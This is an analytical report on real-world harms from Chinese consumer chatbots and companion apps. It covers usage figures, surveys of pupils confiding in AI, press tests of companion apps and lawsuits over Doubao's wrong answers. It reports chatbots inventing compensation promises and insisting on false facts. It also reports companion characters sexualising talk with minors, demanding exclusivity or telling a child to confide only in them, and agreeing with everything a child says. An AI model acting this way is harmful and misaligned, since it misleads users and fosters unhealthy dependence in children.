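# Real-world harms and safety practice in Chinese consumer chatbots

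## Which chatbots do people in China use, and what counts as evidence of harm?

A consumer chatbot is a general AI assistant that a company offers to the public as an app or a website. A large language model, a program that has learned patterns of language from enormous amounts of text, generates replies to what the user types or says. People ask these assistants for facts, help with homework and contracts, medical and legal advice, and sometimes company. A model that drafts good letters can also produce a fluent but false account of a rule, or a bad reply to a user in distress, and either can harm people.

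People in mainland China use domestic chatbots, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer theirs there. Doubao, the most popular, was released to the public in August 2023. By June 2026 it had 382.3 million monthly active users (different people who opened the app at least once that month). Lawsuits, press reports and new regulation have followed. It is harder to establish how much harm the chatbots have caused, because that depends on who uses which product, for what, and on whether anyone would find out if something went wrong.

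### The products and their makers

ByteDance, which also owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok, makes Doubao. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, followed with Kimi in October 2023, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, with Yuanbao in May 2024. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company best known for its openly downloadable models, launched its app in January 2025. The e-commerce group Alibaba did not open its Qwen app (Qianwen in Chinese) for public testing until November 2025. Baidu, the search company, offers Ernie, mostly as an assistant inside its search app. Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate behind the payment service Alipay, runs Ant Afu, which specialises in health questions. There are also dedicated companion apps in which users talk to invented characters, such as Xingye from the Shanghai company MiniMax and Maoxiang from ByteDance.

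The launch dates of the five general assistants come from 财通社's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026), which also relays the June ranking by QuestMobile, a Chinese market-research firm. The Beijing News and the data firm Xsignal publish rival estimates each month. *AI应用月报* (杜, 罗 and 任, 2026) reported the August figures.

| Product | Maker | QuestMobile, June 2026 (millions) | Xsignal, August 2026 (millions) |
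|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 382.3 | 553 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 167.2 | 174.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 129.8 | about 142 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 49.8 | 67.9 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | below 29 | about 35 |
| Ant Afu | Ant Group | 29.0 | no figure |
| Ernie | Baidu | below 29 as a separate app | no figure |

Kimi is small by these standards, and its user numbers fluctuate. Ant Afu ranked fifth in QuestMobile's June ranking with 28.97 million users, so Kimi must have had fewer. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports Xsignal's July figure for Kimi as 42.26 million, up 62 per cent in one month after Moonshot released a new model. In August the number fell by 17.6 per cent, to roughly 35 million.

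Ernie's current audience is harder to estimate, and the uncertainty is large. Xsignal's August report gives a fall of 30 per cent for Ernie Assistant but no total. Baidu (2026) put the assistant's monthly users at 202 million in December 2025, which would have made it one of the largest in the country. But the assistant sits inside the main Baidu app, and 202 million is about 30 per cent of that app's users, according to KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth*. The count may therefore include people who opened Baidu to search and tapped the assistant once, who differ from people who install a chatbot on purpose. The Baidu app's monthly users have since fallen, from 708 million in September 2025 to 604 million a year later, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026), which has no newer number for the assistant.

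The two data firms' figures differ widely even for Doubao, probably in part because their definitions differ. Xsignal's June figure of 528 million covers both the website and the app, according to *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), while QuestMobile's 382.3 million covers only the app. QuestMobile also excludes the assistants that phone makers build into their handsets, according to *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (三言财经, 2026). This exclusion matters because those built-in services had 783 million users in September 2026, against 546 million for the separate apps, according to *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026).

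The rows of the table can't be added up to get a number of people, because many people must use more than one app. Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek alone sum to 679 million users, but QuestMobile counted only 499 million across all standalone AI apps in June, according to 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*. The same report puts China's mobile internet users at 1.282 billion, so about 39 per cent of them opened such an app that month. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*, reported in September that a third firm, Analysys, had counted 577 million monthly users of AI apps. 김 gives this as more than half of mobile internet users, which implies that Analysys uses a smaller total for mobile internet users than QuestMobile.

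Use per person varies a lot between products. In June the average Doubao user opened the app 76.7 times and spent 143.7 minutes in it. That is less than five minutes a day, in visits of under two minutes each, which looks more like looking things up than long conversation. By September Doubao had grown to 419 million users, while the averages had slipped to 72.0 visits and 132.5 minutes. DeepSeek's users opened it about 65 times that month and spent slightly longer in total, at 136.7 minutes. *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一* (李, 2026) puts Yuanbao at 38.7 visits, Kimi at 26.2, and Qwen and Ernie at fewer than 20. These are averages, so the users could include a small group who talk to the app for hours and who are the most likely to matter for some kinds of harm.

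### Assistants and companions

A general assistant answers questions and completes tasks, and each request may have nothing to do with the last. A companion feature is a persona, ready-made or built by the user, that has a name, face and temperament and keeps up a personal relationship with the user. Its purpose is the conversation itself. A false answer from an assistant usually does harm when the user acts on it, for example by cancelling a ticket or taking a pill. The concerns about companions involve slower harms: attachment that crowds out other people, sexual or manipulative talk with a child, or distress when the persona disappears.

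Doubao offered both in one app until July 2026, when ByteDance withdrew its companions under new rules on human-like AI. The Information reported that users could choose their companion's appearance and personality. One user, a 15-year-old in Shanghai who spoke under a pseudonym, described hers as "family, even as a lover", and expected to feel much worse without it.

This arrangement makes the user figures less useful for judging the risk of companions. QuestMobile classes Doubao, Qwen, Yuanbao and Kimi as general assistants and has a separate category for AI social interaction, where a dedicated companion app would belong. Doubao's total of 382.3 million users includes both people who wanted a recipe and the girl in Shanghai. Working out how risky Doubao's companions were would require the number of people who had one, which is certainly smaller.

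Two public bodies appear throughout the Chinese record. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet and AI regulator. It issues binding rules, oversees the registration of public AI services, and can order companies to correct or withdraw a product. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards and tests used to put those rules into practice.

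### Five kinds of evidence

Most of what the public knows begins with reported incidents, in which the use or failure of an AI system led to actual harm and someone described it in the press or online. In May 2026 a user surnamed Li posted that Doubao had told him he could cancel a flight for a 5 per cent fee. The real charge was 40 per cent, and by his account the mistake cost him 600 yuan. If the screenshots are genuine, a report like this shows that a certain failure can happen, and it often preserves the exact words. It doesn't show how often the failure happens. Editors and social media users also favour strange or funny stories, and Li's spread partly because Doubao then wrote him a promise of compensation. A dull error that cost ten thousand people 50 yuan each might never make the news.

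Court and regulatory records are firmer evidence, because a named party makes each claim and the other side can answer it. A man surnamed Shi, from Jiaxing in Zhejiang province, sued Doubao's operator after the chatbot recommended a burial date for his mother that he later learned was inauspicious. At the hearing, the company denied any fault. The record of such a case shows that a dispute exists and what each party claims. Until the court rules, it does not prove that the company did wrong, and even a ruling may be based on the user agreement without settling what caused the harm. The 财通社 article, published in September before either man's case had a reported outcome, reported that a business-records site listed nine cases against the operator. That count covers lawsuits on any subject and includes only people with a legal claim and the patience to pursue it. Regulators' records are similarly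 biased towards whatever the regulator chose to look for.

Surveys can reach people who would never sue or talk to a reporter. With a well-drawn sample, they can estimate how many teenagers confide in a chatbot, or how many adults have acted on medical advice from one. But if a single survey finds that pupils who chat with an AI every night are lonelier than the rest, it cannot show whether the chatbot made them lonely or they turned to it because they were lonely. Respondents also forget, and some will not admit to a romantic relationship with an AI on a school questionnaire.

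An outside test does not depend on memory or publicity. The tester sends the same messages to several products and scores the replies. A researcher might pose as a user who mentions a plan for suicide and note which apps give a hotline number and which carry on chatting. This is the fairest way to compare products, and it can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But it does not measure harm directly, because it does not show how many real users write such messages or what they do after reading the reply. Results also go out of date quickly because companies update their models without notice. A model tested through a developer's interface may also lack the public app's filters.

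The remaining source of evidence is what the companies themselves disclose. This could be the best evidence, because only the operator holds the conversations and could count how many mention self-harm, or how many accounts belong to children. But the operator also chooses what to release and how to define it. Baidu, for example, drew its figure of 202 million from its internal accounts, and outsiders cannot recompute it. The same problem would apply to a safety claim, such as a company's statement that its filters catch nearly all dangerous requests.

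### Why a count of incidents means little by itself

It is tempting to rank chatbots by the number of bad stories about them. The trouble is that three quantities determine how many stories appear. Write N for the number of users, h for the chance that a user comes to harm in a given period, and p for the chance that a case of harm becomes public. The expected number of reported incidents is then

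R = N × h × p

and only R is visible in the news. What people want to know is h.

Doubao had 7.7 times as many users (N) as Yuanbao in June. If the two were equally safe and the press paid equal attention to both, we would still expect nearly eight reported incidents involving Doubao for every one involving Yuanbao. Doubao's users also opened their app almost twice as often as Yuanbao's in September, so if harm depends on how often people use the product, the expected ratio rises to about fourteen to one. Ten news stories about harm involving Doubao and one involving Yuanbao would therefore be no reason to think Doubao is more dangerous.

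Trends in reported incidents also need to be compared with user numbers. Doubao's monthly users rose by 172 per cent in the year to June 2026, so if reported incidents had doubled, the rate per user would have fallen. Holiday promotions can change user numbers even faster. On Xsignal's figures, Qwen rose from 72 million users in January to 322 million in February, when companies were handing out cash for the Spring Festival, and then fell back below 200 million.

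The chance that a harm is reported, p, is the bigger problem, because nobody has measured it. Suppose that one in a million of Doubao's 382.3 million users suffers serious harm each month, and that one such case in a hundred becomes public. That makes about 382 people harmed and about four stories. If the app were ten times safer but one case in ten became public, about 38 people would be harmed and there would still be about four stories. A reader who has only the stories cannot tell these two situations apart. The rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any real count.

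A case becomes public only if someone suspects that the chatbot played a part and is willing to speak, and a journalist or court is able and willing to publish. For a death, that suspicion may depend on a relative unlocking the phone and reading the conversations. Each step can fail for reasons unrelated to the product's safety, and the odds may differ between a lost airfare and a suicide, or between China and the United States. A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe, and no evidence that catastrophic harm has gone unreported.

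A chatbot can also be blamed for harm it didn't cause. Among several hundred million users, some will harm themselves in any month for reasons unrelated to an app they opened that day. A chat log on the phone shows that the person used the chatbot, but judging whether it made things worse requires knowing what the log contains and what the person would have done without the chatbot.

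## What harm to mental health and to children has been reported?

Surveys provide the firmest evidence, although they measure young people's reliance on chatbots better than they measure harm. In the summer of 2025 Sun Hongyan and colleagues at the China Youth and Children Research Center questioned 8,563 primary and secondary pupils in seven provinces and municipalities. Of these, 61.7 per cent said they had used generative AI. Among those users, 46.4 per cent chose to tell an AI about their troubles rather than the people around them. About a fifth said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. These answers describe preferences and do not show whether confiding in a chatbot left pupils better or worse off.

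### Pupils who confide in AI

Newspapers disagree about the base of these percentages. *当AI偷走孩子的心，家校如何补位* (2026) in the China Youth Daily (中国青年报) applies the 46.4 per cent to all pupils, while *15岁女生因情绪问题就医，反复提到“至关重要的朋友”，竟然是AI？* (2026) in the People's Daily (人民日报) applies it only to pupils who use AI. The survey also found that 71.0 per cent use AI to complete homework, which is impossible as a share of all pupils if only 61.7 per cent have ever used AI. This suggests that the People's Daily is right. Multiplying each figure by 0.617 gives an estimate for all pupils.

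| Answer | Reported share | Implied share of all pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to complete homework | 71.0% | 43.8% |
| Confide in AI when troubled | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| Chat with AI or share feelings with it | 35.2% | 21.7% |
| Only want to chat with AI, not real people | 21.5% | 13.3% |

Somewhat more than a quarter of pupils confide in AI, and perhaps one in eight would rather talk only to AI. The last row is the least certain, because the newspapers don't make clear which group the percentage refers to. Oddly, more users reported confiding in AI than chatting or sharing feelings with it. Perhaps some pupils who say they would turn to an AI rarely do.

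Zou (2026), in *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds*, names Beijing and Guangdong among the seven regions. None of the three articles explains how the researchers chose the schools or whether a teacher was in the room when pupils answered, and either could matter considerably. That same summer, the China National Academy of Educational Sciences ran a much larger survey of more than 320,000 pupils in 31 provinces. According to 人民日报, 85.6 per cent of pupils in central and western China had used AI for homework, about twice the share that Sun's figures imply. Region, age and wording may explain part of the gap. Pupils' answers about whom they would rather confide in are more sensitive to wording than their answers about homework, so 28.6 per cent cannot be treated as a precise national figure.

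More than 24 per cent of primary pupils only wanted to chat with AI, the highest share of any age group. The figure was 51.2 per cent among pupils on bad terms with their teachers, nearly 30 points higher than among pupils on good terms, 中国青年报 reports. This could mean that children without a trusted adult turn to a chatbot, or that children absorbed in a chatbot get on worse at school.

Adults often don't know about this. In the larger survey, only 17.8 per cent of parents and 13.8 per cent of teachers thought that pupils commonly used AI, and Sun found that 67.9 per cent of families had no rules for using it. Parents who don't know about the chats are unlikely to connect them with a child's withdrawal. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, according to official figures, and 26.4 per cent of them, or about 159 million, were 19 or younger.

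A newspaper poll suggests that university students confide in AI even more readily. 中国青年报's *AI进入大学生社交圈* (2026) reports on 1,078 questionnaires, mostly from students. About 23 per cent said they told AI their private worries without holding back, and another 20 per cent shared most of them. The newspaper's headline figure of over 70 per cent who treat AI as someone to chat with includes the 34 per cent who chat only now and then and rarely mention anything private.

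Their reasons were mostly practical. They said that AI is available in the middle of the night (53 per cent), that some things are too embarrassing to tell a friend (46 per cent), and that AI doesn't judge (40 per cent). Only 16 per cent said they had no suitable friend to talk to, so most of these students seem to use the chatbot in addition to talking to friends. However, people who answer a poll about AI and social life may use AI more than other students do.

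Some users feel better after talking to a chatbot. One student, Shu Kexin, had long felt ashamed of reading light fiction, and a role-play character persuaded her that such books were a reasonable way to cope with stress. A secondary pupil in Henan, whose parents work in Beijing, said of confiding in AI that "anyway, your mood gets a bit better". Of the students who had asked AI about social problems, half found the advice effective or of considerable value, and another 42 per cent found it somewhat helpful but not well suited to real life. This is decent evidence of short-term relief, but it is self-reported, and without a comparison group it can't show whether a diary or a phone call would have worked as well.

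### Chatbots and depression

Reports of a link between chatbot use and depression among Chinese students probably come from a 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues of 1,004 university students, mostly aged 18 to 20. The review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises the results. Of the students, 45.8 per cent used chatbots, typically on one to three days a week, and 8.3 per cent reported heavy dependence. Students who used chatbots more or were more dependent on them tended to have higher depression scores, and moderate to severe depression was more common among users than non-users.

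Zhang and colleagues questioned each student only once, so they could not tell whether the chatbot use or the depression came first. Something else, such as trouble at home, may also cause both.

Chatbot use and depression can be strongly linked even if chatbots do no harm. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 students are depressed and chatbots have no effect on anyone's mood. Depressed students like chatbots more, so 70 per cent of them use one (140 people), compared with 40 per cent of the others (320 people). That makes 460 users, or 46 per cent of students, close to the share in the real survey. Depression is nearly three times as common among users (140 of 460, or 30 per cent) as among non-users (60 of 540, or 11 per cent).

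Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that depression comes before dependence. They found that less resilient students tended to be more depressed, and that depression statistically accounted for some of their greater dependence on chatbots. But a mediation analysis like this one assumes an order of events, and data from a single questionnaire cannot prove it.

Researchers in other countries have found similar links, so there is little reason to blame anything specific to Chinese products. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* found that, among 20,847 people, those who used AI daily had 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The difference is modest. If 20 per cent of the comparison group had depression this severe, about 24.5 per cent of daily users would. A survey of 298 health-sciences students in the United Arab Emirates also found more depression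 and anxiety among chatbot users. The researchers, writing in *New Horizons in Higher Education*, thought the likelier explanation was that students were using chatbots to seek help.

Some evidence also supports a common cause. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who reported emotional abuse were both more anxious and more dependent on AI. The researchers again surveyed participants only once and did not claim to have found a cause.

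Studies that follow the same people over time help, but their results are not simple either. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times. Those more dependent on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and this lower avoidance was linked to slightly less anxiety later. The researchers warn against concluding that dependence protects anyone. Their scale measured things like feeling insecure without AI, so it might not distinguish students who rely on AI for essays from those in love with a chatbot character. A convincing test of harm would have to measure mood before heavy use began, or ask randomly chosen heavy users to cut down.

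The OECD's *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a study that tracked over 25,000 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Those who used AI to complete homework scored lower in exams than those who did not, by at most 20 per cent, with the largest losses in the humanities. AI may not have caused the gap, since pupils who were already falling behind may have been the most tempted to let it do the work. If the effect is real, it may affect far more children than emotional dependence does, because homework is the most common use.

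### Companion apps under test

The best evidence of what chatbots tell children comes from reporters who tested companion apps themselves, since surveys reveal little about this. Between late April and early May 2026, the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报) tested several apps, including EchoMe, Zhumengdao ("Dream-building Island") and Miaowu Xiaoshouji ("Meow Phone"), and reported the results in *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). Users could skip the youth mode with one tap. Many of the ready-made characters were scantily dressed women, and the conversations were full of sexual innuendo. One character responded to a mention of junior high school by saying that it is never too early to start dating. Some apps also charged users to unlock intimate scenes.

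*触目惊心！知名平台被曝涉黄后，还有大量低俗色情内容* (2026), a National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) article relaying the same investigation, adds that users could choose plots labelled "violence", "mistress" or "divorce quarrel". In March, the City News Service column *Soft Porn-spewing Chatbots Need to Shut Up* (2026) had already objected to similar storylines in an app called Cos Love.

Regulators intervened after the May report, and EchoMe left the app stores. Reporters from 南方都市报 checked Miaowu again on 15 July, the day new national rules on human-like AI took effect. Miaowu had added real-name checks, but the reporters still found sexualised characters in its public library, including one described as a 16-year-old girl, and a storyline about a romance with the user's younger sister.

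南方都市报's *AI拟人化新规前夜* (2026) describes a broader and more systematic test that the newspaper's research arm ran just before the rules took effect. The test covered ten apps: Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao, Pengpeng, Tiantianquan, PinkTalk, talkmaker, Yuni Neko, Youguang and Pociyuan Lianren. All ten had a minor mode, a restricted version for under-18s, but only two made any real attempt to check age. Zhumengdao demanded identification when the tester wrote "I am a 12-year-old pupil", and talkmaker asked about age at registration. Pengpeng let anyone start a romance without opening an account.

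The testers then switched on each app's minor mode and asked its characters to become a parent, a sibling or a partner. None of the ten apps fully blocked such relationships. A character in Maoxiang accepted the role of father and told the supposed child to confide only in him from then on. In Zhumengdao, a character hesitated to be the user's boyfriend or girlfriend, then agreed and soon asked the user to swear not to like anyone else. Several apps refused a direct request for romance but allowed it once the tester wrote into the story that time had passed and the two had grown close. The filters evidently checked each message separately, without accounting for earlier ones in which the user had said they were a child.

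The apps did better when the tester claimed to want no human company at all. Most encouraged the tester to stay in touch with parents and friends, but characters in talkmaker and Zhumengdao went along with the claim. Youguang and Yuni Neko agreed to chat until dawn, and neither showed a usage-time reminder during the test.

A third investigation, *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (北京日报, Beijing Daily, 2026), examined paid features. Published two days after the rules took effect, it described how Xingye sells secrets about its characters. After about ten exchanges with a new character, the app showed a notice that a file about the user might have appeared. Reading the file cost 400 "diamonds", or 4 yuan. A record of the character's confession of love cost 200 diamonds, and access to its private memos or secret forum account cost between 250 and 400.

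Each payment is small, and so is the average spending. According to the maker's prospectus, Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, had 1.39 million paying users in the first nine months of 2025 and took in $7.56 million from purchases and subscriptions, or about $5.40 per paying user. A few people could still have spent hundreds of dollars, and neither the article nor the prospectus figures it quotes show how much came from children.

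The reporters published the apps' replies, and one newspaper found broadly the same weaknesses in three rounds of testing, so the apps certainly produced this content. However, the testers were adults who were looking for failures, and they don't report how many attempts each failure took. The published tests show that a child who opened these apps could easily have come across such content. The OECD's *AI Virtual Companion Apps Expose Minors to Sexual and Violent Content* goes further than the tests support by classing the spring findings as an incident in which AI directly harmed minors.

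At least some children reportedly get past the age limits. 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026), from a Guangzhou news service, describes a pupil in the last year of junior high school who had used a companion app for two years and nine months. She held four accounts, three of them registered to adults. The adult accounts mostly offered romance and had no time limit, while the minor account offered friendship. Another pupil, in Beijing, complained that minor mode refused nearly everything except homework questions.

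### Dependence in the clinic

Most of the clinical evidence comes from one psychiatric hospital, Beijing Anding. Zheng Yi, its chief expert in child psychiatry, told China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) that about 70 per cent of the hospital's young patients overuse the internet to some degree, and that 20 to 30 per cent of those are hooked on chatting with AI (*比沉迷游戏更隐蔽，“你已经被完全控制了”*, 2026). These figures imply that 14 to 21 per cent of the hospital's young patients are hooked on AI chat. The share among children in general must be far lower, because these patients were already ill enough to see a psychiatrist.

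These patients usually come because of anxiety or depression, or because they have stopped going to school, and doctors learn of their chatbot use later. Most are between 12 and 16, introverted and struggling with schoolwork. Slightly more are girls than boys, unlike gaming addicts, and Zheng attributes this to girls' greater interest in emotional conversation.

A colleague at the hospital told the state broadcaster, in 央视新闻's *警惕！孩子不想和真人聊只想问AI* (2026), that such cases had grown explosively over the past year or two. There is no reason to doubt that doctors see more of them, but the number of users has also grown steeply, and doctors may have become more likely to ask. Zheng said in 凤凰网科技's *游戏之后，我们要开始担心孩子对AI上瘾吗？* (2026) that young patients in China mostly use Doubao, which is to be expected because it is the most popular app. Zheng also said that the problems were common to all such products.

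Zheng does not consider AI addiction a disease, or at least not yet. In both interviews Zheng describes it as a psychological dependence, on the same spectrum as excessive gaming, and says that it and a child's existing illness make each other worse. Most children have no serious physical symptoms when someone cuts off their internet access. Tang Yicheng, who works at a Beijing mental health centre, notes that there is no established way to assess AI addiction and doubts that its link with other problems is simple cause and effect. Tang thinks some children turn to AI as a last resort.

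Zheng is leading work on an expert consensus that would divide internet use, including AI use, into healthy, excessive and pathological. More than three hours a day with AI is a reason for concern, but Zheng treats the hours as a rough guide. Zheng gives more weight to whether the child has lost control, whether chats displace schoolwork, and whether the child's social life has suffered. This seems sensible, because a child could spend the same two hours revising for an exam or talking to a jealous virtual boyfriend.

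In clinicians' accounts of how dependence develops, the chats at first distract and calm an anxious child, and parents may be relieved that the shouting has stopped. Qin Ling, a Shanghai school researcher who has studied AI companions for children in rural areas, also told 人民日报 that these companions ease anxiety to some extent without solving the underlying problem. Problems start when the app agrees with everything the child says. Huang Xuebing, who heads the clinical psychology centre at Peking University Sixth Hospital, explains that a therapist accepts a patient's feelings but keeps testing the patient's beliefs against reality. A child who hears only agreement misses this testing and finds ordinary criticism from parents and classmates harder to bear.

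Sun gave 凤凰网科技 an example of this. A child who had quarrelled with their mother over half a cup of a soft drink complained to an AI, which replied that the mother lacked empathy. The mechanism is plausible if a child has hundreds of such exchanges, but the evidence so far consists of clinical impressions and anecdotes like this one. No published study has followed Chinese children through the stages.

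The individual cases vary a lot in how much they prove:

- An 18-year-old in Hebei with bipolar disorder had talked to AI for three or four hours a day for three months. She had once asked it how to punish people who ignored her. Her diagnosis came years earlier and she had already left school, so the chatbot can't have caused either, and whether it made her worse is unknown. 中国新闻周刊 tells her story under a pseudonym.
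- A six-year-old in Fujian set up dozens of AI characters, chatted late into the night and lost interest in going out. His mother limited the chats, and after a period that she compared to withdrawal he recovered. This is a stronger case, because the behaviour changed when the use did. But she also made him play with classmates for an hour after school and spend time outdoors, which might have been enough by itself. It comes from the same magazine.
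- The mother of a five-year-old told 央视新闻 that he had begun to scream and threaten people who didn't give in to him. She read the logs and found gory and even sexual content, which the AI had kept elaborating. The logs are good evidence of what he saw. That they caused the tantrums is her inference, and the report does not name the app.
- A 15-year-old girl in treatment at Anding kept mentioning a vitally important friend, who turned out to be an AI. 人民日报 does not claim that the AI made her ill.

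A sixth-grade girl who had set up a virtual boyfriend told 中国青年报 that she covered her camera and asked him to guess what she was wearing. She said he correctly described a pink coat, then told her he was a human employee. She deleted her account. Nobody has confirmed her story, and chatbots sometimes claim to be human. But if she remembered it correctly, the danger came from a person watching a child through an app and had little to do with AI.

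### Deaths, delusions and "extreme incidents"

In February, Singer and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, that China had not yet had highly publicised incidents like those behind the American lawsuits over suicides. This does not rule out less publicised cases in which someone died after a Chinese chatbot encouraged self-harm.

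Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, 贾 and 龙 (2025), commented on the draft rules for human-like AI four days after their release. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, they wrote that, according to media reports, some "extreme incidents" had already occurred with such services and had made regulation more urgent. They name no incident, victim or country.

The lawyers probably meant the American cases. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy circles often cite the death of a Florida teenager who had grown attached to a character on the American service Character.AI. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses the same Chinese phrase as the lawyers for suicides of under-age users in the United States. This evidence is circumstantial because the phrase is common. The lawyers could have had a Chinese case in mind, but their sentence isn't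 evidence that one exists.

Chinese journalists also cite cases involving foreign chatbots. In November 2026, 凤凰网's *“我想听什么，AI就说什么，那为什么不可以呢？”* (2026), a long article about people who use AI as a therapist, opened with the death of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who had followed a plan from ChatGPT to come off her medication within weeks. One of the article's main interviewees had built her digital counsellor on Google's Gemini. Neither case is evidence about Doubao or Kimi.

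The evidence on delusions is similarly thin. "AI psychosis" is a popular term, not a diagnosis, for cases in which long conversations with an agreeable chatbot strengthen false beliefs. 凤凰网科技 discusses it mostly through American figures such as Elon Musk. Zheng describes milder but still worrying cases from the clinic. Some adolescents come to believe that their relationship with the AI is real and react as if heartbroken when it ends. Others already feel that life is worthless, and the chatbot goes along with their reasoning until the belief becomes firmer.

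Zheng mentions that some children improved in psychiatric hospital but quickly became dependent on AI again after going home. Chatbots did not necessarily cause the admissions, because these children had other illnesses, and severe conditions such as bipolar disorder make dependence harder to treat. Zheng attributes the relapses to an unbroken vicious circle, often between the child and the parents, and recommends family therapy.

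## What harm has come from wrong answers and actions, and who pays for it?

Wrong answers from chatbots have cost people money and damaged reputations, and Chinese courts have started to decide who bears the loss. Most of the known sums are small. In the reported cases, no user who acted on a wrong answer has so far recovered anything, and those who published one have had to apologise and pay. A lawyer whom Baidu's AI falsely described as a convict won his case but received no damages.

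### Two lawsuits against Doubao

According to 财通社, Li cancelled a flight without checking the airline's website after Doubao told him the fee was 5 per cent, and he had to pay 40 per cent. When he complained, Doubao offered to help him recover the money and to pay him 600 yuan if he hadn't got it back by 6 May. It also drew up a "compensation pledge". No money arrived, and Doubao then said that, as an AI, it couldn't make transfers.

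On 12 May Li sued Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology, the company that operates Doubao. He used Doubao to draft the complaint, and when he asked it whether he needed a lawyer, it replied that he could win by himself.

Chatbots make promises like this because a language model generates text that fits the conversation, and an apology with an offer of compensation fits a customer's complaint. The model can write the offer even though it has no way to pay. In 2025 an AI offered a security guard a 100,000-yuan contract for his poetry and proposed a date for signing it, but the deal never happened, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*.

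In the burial case, Shi's mother died on 17 April 2026, and a feng shui master hired by the family chose 20 April for the burial. Shi objected because that was the fourth day, and local custom disfavours even numbers. He asked Doubao, which recommended 19 April as the safest choice. When he later asked what time of day would be best, Doubao suggested between 7 and 9 o'clock but added that 19 April was not a suitable date. The family had already told the relatives, so the burial went ahead. Soon afterwards a relative was badly hurt in a traffic accident, and the family blamed the date.

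Shi complained to the operator, got no reply and sued for an apology and damages. He has not disclosed the amount, according to IT之家's *因AI信息前后矛盾影响家庭关系，男子起诉平台要求赔礼道歉* (2026).

Doubao's user agreement makes users bear the consequences of acting on the chatbot's answers, according to 经视直播's *男子让豆包选下葬母亲“吉日”* (2026). Under the agreement, answers are for reference only and are not professional advice, and users should consult a professional about anything with major consequences. Shi's side argues that these are standard terms, which the company wrote in advance without negotiation, and that they put too much of the burden on users. It also argues that a general warning is inadequate and that the operator failed to check its sources.

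Chinese courts enforce standard terms if the company has drawn enough attention to them. 张 (2026), in *选错航班退票仅退213元，旅客起诉航司被驳回*, reports that a Beijing court recently upheld an airline's refund rules against a passenger who admitted noticing them and ticking the box without reading them. But those rules only set the fee for cancelling a ticket. Doubao's terms state that users are responsible for every consequence of an answer, so a court might find them more one-sided.

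Shi's bigger difficulty is causation. A lawyer who commented on the case said Shi must prove that the operator was at fault and that this fault caused his loss, and that a wrong answer alone is not enough. A court is unlikely to find that a burial date caused a traffic accident. The family quarrel is a more realistic harm, but it is hard to value in money, and Shi had set aside a specialist's advice before he asked Doubao.

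The Jiashan County People's Court has held a hearing in Shi's case, but neither lawsuit had a reported outcome by 20 September 2026. Shi's case is one of the nine listed against Doubao's operator as of that date.

### Does a chatbot's promise bind the company?

A ruling from the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, is the best guide to how these cases may end. It was the first Chinese judgment on harm from a hallucination, a false statement that a model generates as if it were fact. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (宋 and 吴, 2026) gives the fullest account.

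On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, it insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after he pasted in information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court has not named the company behind the chatbot.

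Liang argued that the company had to honour the promise. In Chinese law, a promise of this kind needs a declaration of intent, meaning that a person or organisation expresses a will to take on a legal obligation. The court found no such declaration, for four reasons:

- An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot make a declaration itself or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or communicating its own intentions.
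- Ordinary social expectations and business practice did not give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it would accept being bound by what the model generated.

Chinese courts do hold sellers to generous promises that a person makes on their behalf. In one case, a shop's livestream host promised tenfold compensation for fakes, and the court made the shop pay 10,000 yuan over a 1,000-yuan bracelet. The difference is that the host's job was to sell the shop's goods.

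Two of the four reasons depend on what this company did. They might not protect an airline that used a chatbot to quote its own refund fees, because customers could reasonably think the airline had chosen to communicate its prices that way. A general assistant that talks about every airline is much further from making an offer on anyone's behalf.

The court announced the ruling on 29 December 2025, though some accounts date it to January 2026, when English-language coverage appeared. Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final, but other Chinese courts do not have to follow it. The full text was still unpublished in February, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a summary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons.

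### Why the provider has to be at fault

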